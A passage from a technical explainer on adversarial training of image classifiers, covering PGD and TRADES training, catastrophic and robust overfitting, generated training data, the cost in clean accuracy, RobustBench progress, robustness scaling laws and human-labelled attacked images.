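Here θ is the weights and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimisation searches for weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the images.

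For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the inner problem has an exact answer. The worst perturbation lowers the right class's lead by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right).$$

With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the attack reduces a lead of 2 by 0.7, to 1.3, which raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.24. Adversarial training can lower this loss by increasing the lead or shrinking the weights, whereas ordinary training hardly penalises large weights once the lead is big enough.

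A deep network has no such formula, so PGD approximates the inner maximum. One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Start each image at a random point within its budget and run PGD against the current network, usually for seven to ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
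5. Discard the altered images, take the next batch, and attack the updated network.

The procedure depends on PGD finding something close to the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. They concluded that an attack using only gradients was unlikely to find a perturbation with a much higher loss. This is evidence about typical images, but it doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst perturbation. If the exact worst-case loss were known and small enough, it would guarantee robustness on the training images, but PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss.

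Their best networks had robust accuracies of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to label clean images, which supports Kurakin and colleagues' guess about their own failure.

### Why the examples must be fresh

Adding a fixed, precomputed set of adversarial examples to the training data would take much less computation but protects poorly, because an adversarial example exploits the slopes of a particular network, and retraining changes those slopes.

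The linear CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section has weights of size 0.01, and a perturbation computed for it at 8/255 shifts its score by 0.96. If retraining reverses the signs of a quarter of the weights without changing their sizes, the stored perturbation pushes the score the wrong way in a quarter of the pixels, and its total effect falls to 0.48. An attacker who recomputes the perturbation for the new weights can again shift the score by 0.96. The retrained classifier therefore looks more robust on the stored images, although its margins may be no larger.

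Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, measured this ageing in a deep network. They trained a WideResNet, a wide variant of the residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs with fresh PGD examples, then tested the finished network on adversarial images computed against its earlier versions. It labelled images from the first epochs about as accurately as clean images. Images from about epoch 100 onward lowered its accuracy much more. By then, a cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) had slowed changes to the network.

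The same problem affects measurement. If a developer scores every checkpoint on one stored set of adversarial images, the score will rise as the network diverges from the version used to generate them, so the developer needs to generate new adversarial images for each checkpoint.

### The cost

An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten more of each, so each update takes about eleven times as much computation.

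Measured times are somewhat better. Gupta and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in 1.1 hours without attacks and 6.8 hours with ten-step PGD, and a WideResNet in 2.2 and 14.7 hours, so training with attacks took six to seven times as long. Part of the saving probably comes from the attack's backward passes, which compute slopes only for the pixels, not the weights. If a forward pass, the slopes for the pixels and the slopes for the weights each take one unit of time, an ordinary update takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2. Ten attack steps and an update then take 23 units, about 7.7 times as long as an ordinary update. Work that doesn't grow with the number of steps, such as loading images, lowers the ratio further.

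### TRADES

The min-max objective has no separate term for accuracy on unaltered images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into natural error, the share of images misclassified without any attack, and boundary error, the share classified correctly but within ε of a decision boundary. Classifier A in the ten-image example has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40% at ε = 8, which add up to its robust error of 50%.

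Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are the same and grows as they differ. The attack therefore searches for the change that moves the prediction furthest. It does not need the label, so the second term can also use unlabelled images, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does in one of its training objectives.

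The weight β sets how much consistency matters relative to clean accuracy. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence, with the clean prediction as the reference, is 0.23. At β = 1 the total loss is 0.33. At β = 5 it is 1.24, and the divergence term accounts for more than 90% of it.

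Raising β does not always increase robustness. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tried values from 2 to 8 on CIFAR-10 with a million artificial training images. As β rose, clean accuracy fell steadily from 92.46% to 90.25%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 62.32% to 63.35% at β = 5, then fell slightly at 8.

### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

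Because PGD takes so much computation, researchers became interested again in training with a single step. "Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass both to change the pixels and to update the weights, and repeats every batch several times. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses a simpler method, the fast gradient sign method with each perturbation started at a random point within the budget. Each update takes two passes instead of the eleven that ten-step PGD needs.

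They tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with a strong version of PGD, using 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Training with seven-step PGD instead | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

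In Wong and colleagues' results, the one-step method scored more than four points lower than PGD training when both used the same techniques to speed up training, although they describe the two methods as equal. The one-step method took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD.

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD rises normally for many epochs and then suddenly falls to almost zero. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) records one collapse after around 15,000 batches. Clean accuracy does not help predict the collapse, and the two collapsed networks are more accurate on clean images than the most robust of the one-step networks.

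Accuracy under the training attack can't be used to detect the problem either. A one-step attack assumes that the slope at its starting point stays the same along the whole step, and training can produce a network for which this is false. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 at the original image, trails by 1 halfway along the step, and leads by 1 at the end. The one-step attack tests only the end, where the label is correct. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the error in the middle. Training continues to lower the one-step loss while the network misclassifies other images within the budget.

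#### Why a random start helps

In all the failures in the table, the network trained only on the corners of the permitted region. A full step of 8/255 from the original image moves every pixel value to the edge of its permitted range, unless its gradient is zero. (The limits of 0 and 1 for a valid image are another minor exception.) A step of 16/255 from anywhere in the range does the same, because the projection cuts it back to the edge. Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start works because it trains the network on a wider variety of perturbations.

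*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this in favour of a simpler reason, that the perturbations are shorter. From a random start, a step of 8/255 leaves about half the pixel values at the edge of the allowed range and spreads the rest evenly between the original value and the edge. The perturbation is therefore typically √(2/3), or 82%, of the full length, and the slope at the start is a better guide over a shorter distance. An experiment in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) is consistent with this, since training that started from the original image with a step of only 4/255 did not collapse, even without randomness.

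Neither remedy is reliable. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 16/255, while ten-step PGD training reached 30.65%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only postponed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. It proposes starting each attack from an adversarial perturbation instead of a random one, so that the single step stays effective.

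A network can also recover from a collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* left out the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. Accuracy under attack fell and recovered several times, and the network ended up robust. The paper concludes that successful one-step training depends on recovering from these collapses, not on the random start itself.

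All of this depends on noticing the collapse, which only a multi-step attack reveals. A developer can run PGD on a small sample of images throughout training and return to an earlier checkpoint when the score drops. For the training run that started from the original image, stopping in time raised the final accuracy under PGD from zero to 38.86%. However, clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended after less than two thirds of the usual time.

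### Robust overfitting

Training with a strong attack avoids this collapse, but the network can still lose robustness more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network as it trained. The robust error on test images reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. It then rose for the rest of the run, ending at 51.4%, while the loss on attacked training images continued to fall.

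This is robust overfitting. The network keeps getting better at resisting real attacks on its training images, but the improvement no longer carries over to new ones. The training attack still works, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset, ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
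| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

The size of the ImageNet increase is uncertain because the figure comes from continuing to train a published network and varied widely over the last five epochs. The same pattern appeared under ℓ2 budgets, with an increase of 2.7 points on CIFAR-10.

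Cutting the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but did not remove the rise, and the lowest error was higher. Wider networks reached lower robust errors but still overfitted. The usual remedies for overfitting helped less than stopping earlier. On a ResNet18, training ended at a robust error of 48.8% with cutout, which masks a square of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, while early stopping reached 46.9%.

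When training stops also affects comparisons between methods. Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, which looked like a clear advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, and its robust error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6%. When they stopped ordinary PGD training at its best epoch, the same architecture had a robust error of 42.3% under the attack used in the TRADES paper. Most of the apparent advance had come from comparing the best checkpoint of one method with the last checkpoint of another.

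### Stopping on held-out robust accuracy

The clearest practical use of a robustness score as a measure of progress is to decide when to stop adversarial training. Choosing the best epoch on the test set makes the reported score slightly too good, because the test images have then influenced the choice. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The procedure is short:

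1. Train on the remaining 49,000 images.
2. After each epoch, run a fresh PGD attack on the 1,000 held-out images and record the robust accuracy.
3. Save the network whenever this accuracy reaches a new high.
4. At the end, keep the saved network and test it once, with a stronger attack, on the test set.

The network they chose this way had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set. The best checkpoint, which they could identify only by looking at the test set, had 46.7%. A sample of 1,000 images is too small to tell neighbouring epochs apart, but easily large enough to detect a decline of eight points. Running ten PGD steps on 1,000 images adds less than 2% to the computation in an epoch of ten-step adversarial training.

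Clean accuracy would be a poor substitute for robust accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 run that Wang and colleagues report, clean test accuracy fell by 2.2 points between the best epoch and the last, while accuracy under PGD fell by 9.0. Robust accuracy works as a measure of progress here, but not in the ordinary runs of Mickisch and colleagues, because the training loss here rewards robustness directly. A peak in held-out robust accuracy therefore marks the point at which training stops improving robustness on new images.

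### Training on generated images

More data can remove robust overfitting almost completely. Wang and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise in many small steps. They trained WideResNets with the TRADES loss on a mixture of real and generated images, keeping each epoch at 50,000 images. In one series of experiments, they varied only the amount of generated data.

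| Generated images | Best epoch out of 400 | Highest accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66% | 46.47% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96% | 50.02% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85% | 54.95% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69% | 60.32% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85% | 63.69% |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.67% | 64.50% |
| 20 million | 399 | 65.21% | 65.13% |

In another series, with larger batches, the best epoch was 86 out of 400 without generated images and 370 with 20 million. The longest run lasted 2,400 epochs and was best at epoch 2,358. Its final robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.30%, compared with 63.84% after 400 epochs. With enough data, early stopping makes almost no difference, and longer training raises robust accuracy instead of lowering it.

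These results fit the theory of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs more examples than accuracy does. But the diffusion model had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the extra images didn't come from new photographs. Much of the benefit may arise because the network has little chance to memorise them. With 20 million generated images available, each epoch uses 40,000 of them and 10,000 real images. Over 400 epochs, that makes 16 million draws from the generated images, so most of them appear once or not at all. Each real image appears about 80 times instead of 400.

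Image quality also affects robustness. When Wang and colleagues cut the diffusion process from 20 steps to 5, the images became much less realistic and robust accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 63.35% to 57.78%. Beyond about 500,000 images, extra data helped little without a larger network or longer training.

Their full recipe combines TRADES at β = 5 with a running average of the weights, slightly softened labels and large batches. Adding more elaborate image augmentation to the generated data gave no further gain. With 50 million generated images and a larger network, the recipe reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points below the top classifier in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench.

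### When adversarial examples help during training

Adversarial examples generated early in training have little effect on the fully trained network, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether training needs them. In their method, delayed adversarial training, the network trains on unaltered images until its training loss levels off, then on PGD examples. The training times they report imply that the switch came at about epoch 85 of 155. For the WideResNet, training time fell from 14.7 to 7.8 hours, and accuracy under PGD was 49.7%, compared with 48.5% when adversarial examples were used throughout. On a ResNet-50, the two methods performed about equally well. Switching after the learning rate had dropped gave worse results, apparently because the weights could no longer change enough.

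Delayed training convincingly saves time, but the evidence that it improves robustness is weaker. The comparison network trained on adversarial examples for much longer, possibly past its best epoch, so part of its deficit is probably due to robust overfitting. With early stopping, delayed training reached 53.6% robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% with the same architecture, a similar attack, and adversarial examples from the first epoch, although other training settings differed.

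Other experiments suggest that delaying adversarial examples can reduce robustness. Kurakin and colleagues waited for up to 40,000 of about 150,000 updates before adding one-step adversarial examples. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under large perturbations fell by up to 4% with the longer delays. They still chose a delay of 10,000 updates, which had no significant effect and let them reuse one partly trained network for many experiments.

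The right size of perturbation may also change as training proceeds. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives each training image its own perturbation budget. The method raises the budget when PGD fails to change the label and lowers it when PGD succeeds, so ambiguous images end up with small budgets and clear images with large budgets. Early in training, the network makes many errors, which would shrink all the budgets at once, so the method usually begins with ten epochs at a fixed budget. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this warm-up raised accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack from 38.08% to 41.16% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.62% to 87.26%. Adversarial examples in the first epochs therefore mattered in this method, though perhaps mainly because they kept the later budgets from becoming too small.

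## Effects of adversarial training on accuracy, and the limits of scale

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Papers on robust classifiers rarely show by how much, because they report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of the same architecture after standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 robust classifiers on four RobustBench leaderboards.

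### The cost in clean accuracy

For each robust classifier, Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of its architecture after standard training and subtracted it from the robust classifier's clean accuracy. Only 90 classifiers had a published figure for their exact architecture. For another 94, Bunzel used the figure for a related architecture, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Two classifiers had no match.

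| Leaderboard | Robust classifiers | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, direct matches only | Mean loss against the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 classifiers) | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9) | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10) | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30) | 17.9 points |

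On CIFAR-10, the average robust classifier gets 12.5% of ordinary images wrong, compared with 4.9% for its baseline. This is a loss of 7.6 points, or about two and a half times as many mistakes. In a few cases a robust classifier beat its baseline, but by no more than 0.4 points.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high, because some of the losses appear to be measured from a CIFAR-10 baseline. The most robust CIFAR-100 classifier in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported loss of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on the far easier CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, even the WideResNet-28-10 baseline is only 80.75%, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The largest loss on this leaderboard, 34.48 points, fits the same mistake, because Wang and colleagues list an earlier WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 60.86%,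 which is 34.48 points below 95.34%. The average over direct matches avoids this error, but it covers only ten classifiers.

Direct matches aren't exact either. Bunzel's baseline for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, while the standardly trained one on RobustBench has 94.78%, so the training recipe alone shifts the measured loss in accuracy by more than a point. Many of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were also trained on millions of generated images that the baselines didn't have. An ordinary network trained with those images might be more accurate than its published baseline, so the comparison may understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy when both networks have the same data.

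The averages also include both old and new classifiers. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers under ℓ∞ have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98, so the most robust classifiers are now also among the more accurate.

Whether the remaining loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of images carries a worst-case perturbation of 8/255 and every mistake is equally serious. An ordinary classifier with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy gets 94.78(1 − q)% of images right. The 2017 classifier by Mądry and colleagues, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, does better only if q is above about 15%. For the classifier now at the top of RobustBench, with 93.68% and 73.71%, the threshold is about 1.5%.

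### Where adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Adversarial examples can also make a network more accurate, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST in 2014. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list generalisation and transfer learning among the applications of robustness research. For generalisation, they cite AdvProp, a 2019 method by Xie and colleagues that raised accuracy on ImageNet by treating adversarial images as a separate kind of data.

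AdvProp keeps two sets of batch-normalisation statistics, one for original images and one for adversarial images. Suppose a unit's input averages 7 on original images and 3 on adversarial ones. Shared statistics would subtract 5 from both, leaving neither group centred on zero, whereas separate statistics subtract each group's own average. All the other weights learn from both kinds of image. At test time the network uses only the statistics for original images. Kurakin and colleagues had mixed both kinds in every batch, and their network's accuracy on original ImageNet images fell slightly. The contrast with AdvProp suggests that mixed statistics cause some of the usual loss of accuracy, but the two experiments also used different networks and attacks.

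In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and continues training it on a smaller one. Croce and colleagues cite two 2020 papers on this, by Salman and colleagues and by Utrera and colleagues. Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks often make better starting points than ordinary ones, although they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. The adversarially trained networks seem to learn features that are more useful on other datasets.

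VanillaBench can't confirm or refute either result because it covers only classifiers built to resist attacks and measures their accuracy on the dataset they were built for. It does show that the gains don't extend to ordinary adversarial training at the usual perturbation budgets, where clean accuracy nearly always falls.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, show that adversarial training can worsen both clean accuracy and robustness, so a developer who accepts lower clean accuracy may not gain robustness in return. Both worsen only when the training set is small and the attack is "directed", meaning that it removes information about the object itself. Covering part of a bird or darkening it is a directed attack, but adding a faint ℓ∞ pattern over the whole image is not, because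 the object remains fully visible.

They prove the effect for a linear classifier. Each example has d features. The first is the signal, which equals +s in one class and −s in the other, and the rest are random noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker may change only the signal, by up to ε_test, and the classifier trains against the same attack with a budget of ε_train. When there are fewer examples than features, training can separate the classes using the noise alone, with a margin γ of roughly √(d/n) for n examples. The classifier that maximises the margin then gives the signal a weight proportional to s − ε_train and the noise a total weight proportional to γ. Its error rate under attack is

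$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(s-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(s-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\gamma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The error rises with ε_train, so any amount of adversarial training makes the classifier less robust.

With s = 3, a test budget of 2.5, d = 1,000 and n = 50, γ is about 4.5. The standard classifier gives the signal a weight of 3, so on an unaltered example the signal contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to the score, against typical noise of 4.5. During adversarial training, the attack shrinks the signal from 3 to 0.5, so the classifier gives it a weight of only 0.5. On an unaltered example, the signal then contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against the same noise.

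| Error or change | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 2% | 37% |
| Predictions that an attack can change | 37% | 21% |
| Robust error | 37% | 48% |

Adversarial training makes predictions more stable, but many of the stable predictions are wrong. A classifier that hardly uses a signal is less affected by attacks on it.

Photographs gave similar results. In one experiment, Clarysse and colleagues pasted water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds and used 20 images to train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 to tell the two apart. The attack brightened or darkened only the bird, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With early stopping for both methods, the robust error averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training. Without early stopping, the gap was wider. With more than about 200 training images, adversarial training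 gave the lower robust error, as it normally does.

They also trained four networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with a 2 × 2-pixel black square, placed wherever it did the most damage.

| Network | Clean error, standard → adversarial | Predictions changed by the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
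| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

As in the linear example, the predictions of all four networks became harder to change, but the rise in clean error outweighed that gain. The two-point increase for the ResNet34 could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because it is consistent across networks. In a further test with a ResNet18, searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training raised the robust error. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a stronger training attack fixes the problem.

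These results matter to a developer who has a few dozen images per class and worries about stickers, shadows or blur. That developer should also train an ordinary network and compare the two under attack, because adversarial training can reduce the share of predictions that an attack changes without improving robust accuracy. Adversarial training still has a large advantage on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations.

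### Progress on RobustBench

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to track real progress in a field with more than 3,000 papers and many inflated claims. They accept only classifiers that have useful gradients, always give the same output for a given input and don't run an optimisation loop on each input. Defences that break these rules often obstruct the attack without making the classifier more robust. The rules make the scores more comparable, but they also limit the leaderboard to one family of defences, mostly adversarially trained networks.

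The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, shows a long rise in robust accuracy.

| Year | Main addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | a larger network, with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
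| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a better-chosen network size | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points from 2017 to 2020 and by about 8 from 2020 to 2024. Clean accuracy also rose, so the field didn't gain robustness simply by giving up clean accuracy.

Much of the gain came from additional images. The best entry that lists no outside photographs or generated images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%. Better training methods and larger networks therefore account for about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2017, and the other 16 came with extra data and the longer training it allows.

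The 2024 classifier comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still first in the copies of 2 April and 22 May 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first in June. Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse classifier higher, but only by its uncorrected AutoAttack score. As of July 2026, the newest classifier on RobustBench dated from 2024. Two years without a new record could mean that the method is close to its limit, or that few groups want to pay for a larger run on a dataset of tiny images.

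Classifiers are much less robust on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, Wang and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 42.67% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard uses only half the budget (4/255), the best entry in VanillaBench has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%. This entry also uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack alone. Stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy of both MeanSparse entries on CIFAR-10 by two to three points, so the ImageNet figure may be slightly too high.

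### Scaling laws for robustness

More data and computation have raised robust accuracy so far. To test whether a large enough training run would make a classifier fully robust, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources used to train it. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images from seven generators of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is zero when they match.

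One of their formulas, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\gamma}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\lambda},$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and training runs determine the other constants. L is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last is a floor that neither can lower. Better images reduce the floor, but even perfect ones leave it at E.

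Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the formula's main constants to 40 runs on images from the best generator. They then held these constants fixed and used images from three other generators to find the effect of image quality. The formula accurately predicted the loss on images from two generators that they had left out. It fitted the worst generator poorly, so they also tried a more complicated formula, which gave similar conclusions.

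#### Choosing the size of the network

The law shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), while the usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, with D counted in tokens. An image takes far more computation per weight than a token, mainly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions and every training image needs a ten-step attack.

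The best network size grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as computation to the power 0.52. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 3.0 times as large and is trained on about 3.3 times as many images. Moderate departures from the optimum require little extra computation. For example, halving the network's size requires only about 10% more computation for the same loss, and the smaller network runs faster after training.

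By this standard, the record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training run. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that a smaller network trained on more images would do better with the same computation. Their network had 79 million weights instead of 267 million and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. The 73.71% classifier came from a larger run of more than 10²¹ FLOP. These successful predictions are good evidence that the law holds near the range where Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it.

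#### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP

Far outside that range, the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited, perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about a billion times the computation for their best classifier, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

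The exact number is unreliable. The largest network and dataset used for the fit correspond to about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of four billion. A small error in the predicted loss also greatly changes the required computation when the curve is nearly flat. The two formulas with a loss floor place it at 0.48 and 0.52 for perfect images. The first already predicts a loss of 0.53 at 10²⁵ FLOP, so almost all of the estimated computation would go towards lowering the loss by at most another 0.05.

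The law also describes only one recipe, WideResNets trained with TRADES and ten-step PGD. A better architecture or training method would have different constants, and most of the records on RobustBench came from changes to the recipe. It is safer to conclude only that this recipe won't reach 90% at any feasible scale, which leaves open whether another could.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

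The loss may have a floor because the training recipe is flawed or because some attacked images can't be classified correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best classifier mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the attacked versions, said whether their confidence was high or low, and then did the same for the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

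The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. If people also recognised all 7,371 images that the classifier got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

To separate images that were hard to classify correctly from those that were impossible, the team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most raters made the same mistake as the classifier. The rest showed no clear object. The often-quoted figure of about 10% is the estimated human error rate of 9.5%, which is slightly different from the share of invalid images.

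#### How far to trust the human ceiling

All three raters belonged to the research team, and three people are too few to estimate human performance precisely. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across. Three or four points of the 9.5% error therefore come from images that were hard to label before the attack.

The comparison also favours people, because AutoAttack optimised the changes to fool the network. Changes designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. So 90.46% is an estimate of the share of this classifier's adversarial images that people can still recognise, not strictly a robust accuracy for people. Its closeness to the plateau in the scaling law is suggestive, but both figures are rough estimates that rest on different assumptions, and they could agree by chance.

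It takes much less precision to show that some changes within 8/255 alter what a small image shows. This is compatible with the wide separation between classes that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, because an attacker doesn't have to turn one photograph into another from the dataset and can stop at, for example, a blurred shape halfway between a horse and a deer.

#### Reading 100% as the target

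If an attack changes an image of a horse so that most people call it a deer, the answer "deer" still counts as an error. To score 100% at 8/255, a classifier would have to give some images their original labels even though those labels no longer fit. Such a score would more likely indicate a weak attack than a perfect defence.

The best classifier's robust accuracy is 73.71%, which is about 26 points below 100% but about 17 points below the estimated human ceiling of 90.46%. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the test set, its accuracy rose to 79.49%. The classifier still failed on 1,902 images whose objects people could recognise, so invalid images account for a little over a quarter of its errors.

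The corrected test set can't simply replace the old one, because AutoAttack computes new changes for every classifier. An image that became unrecognisable in the attack on this network may stay clear in an attack on another, so removing it for every classifier could hide real failures. To measure how close a new classifier comes to human performance, a tester would have to save the adversarial images generated against it and show them to people. At smaller budgets fewer images should become ambiguous, so the ceiling should be closer to human accuracy on clean images.

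## Robust classifiers tested against human judgement and unfamiliar changes

The human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images showed that a robustness score can reward a classifier for keeping a label that most people would no longer give. A high score might therefore be weak evidence that the classifier sorts images as a person would. The score also measures robustness only to the kind of change included in the threat model.

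### Excessive invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that keep the same label when a change within the perturbation budget alters an image's true class. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which the label changes but the true class does not.

Suppose the nearest image that people would read as a "5" is at a pixel distance of 0.35 from a certain "3". A classifier that is robust to changes of up to 0.4 in that "3" must label the "5" as a "3" too. Lowering the limit to 0.3 avoids this mistake. But a change of size 0.5, such as a slight shift of the digit, may still leave a clear "3", and the classifier isn't protected against it. No single limit handles both cases, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see.

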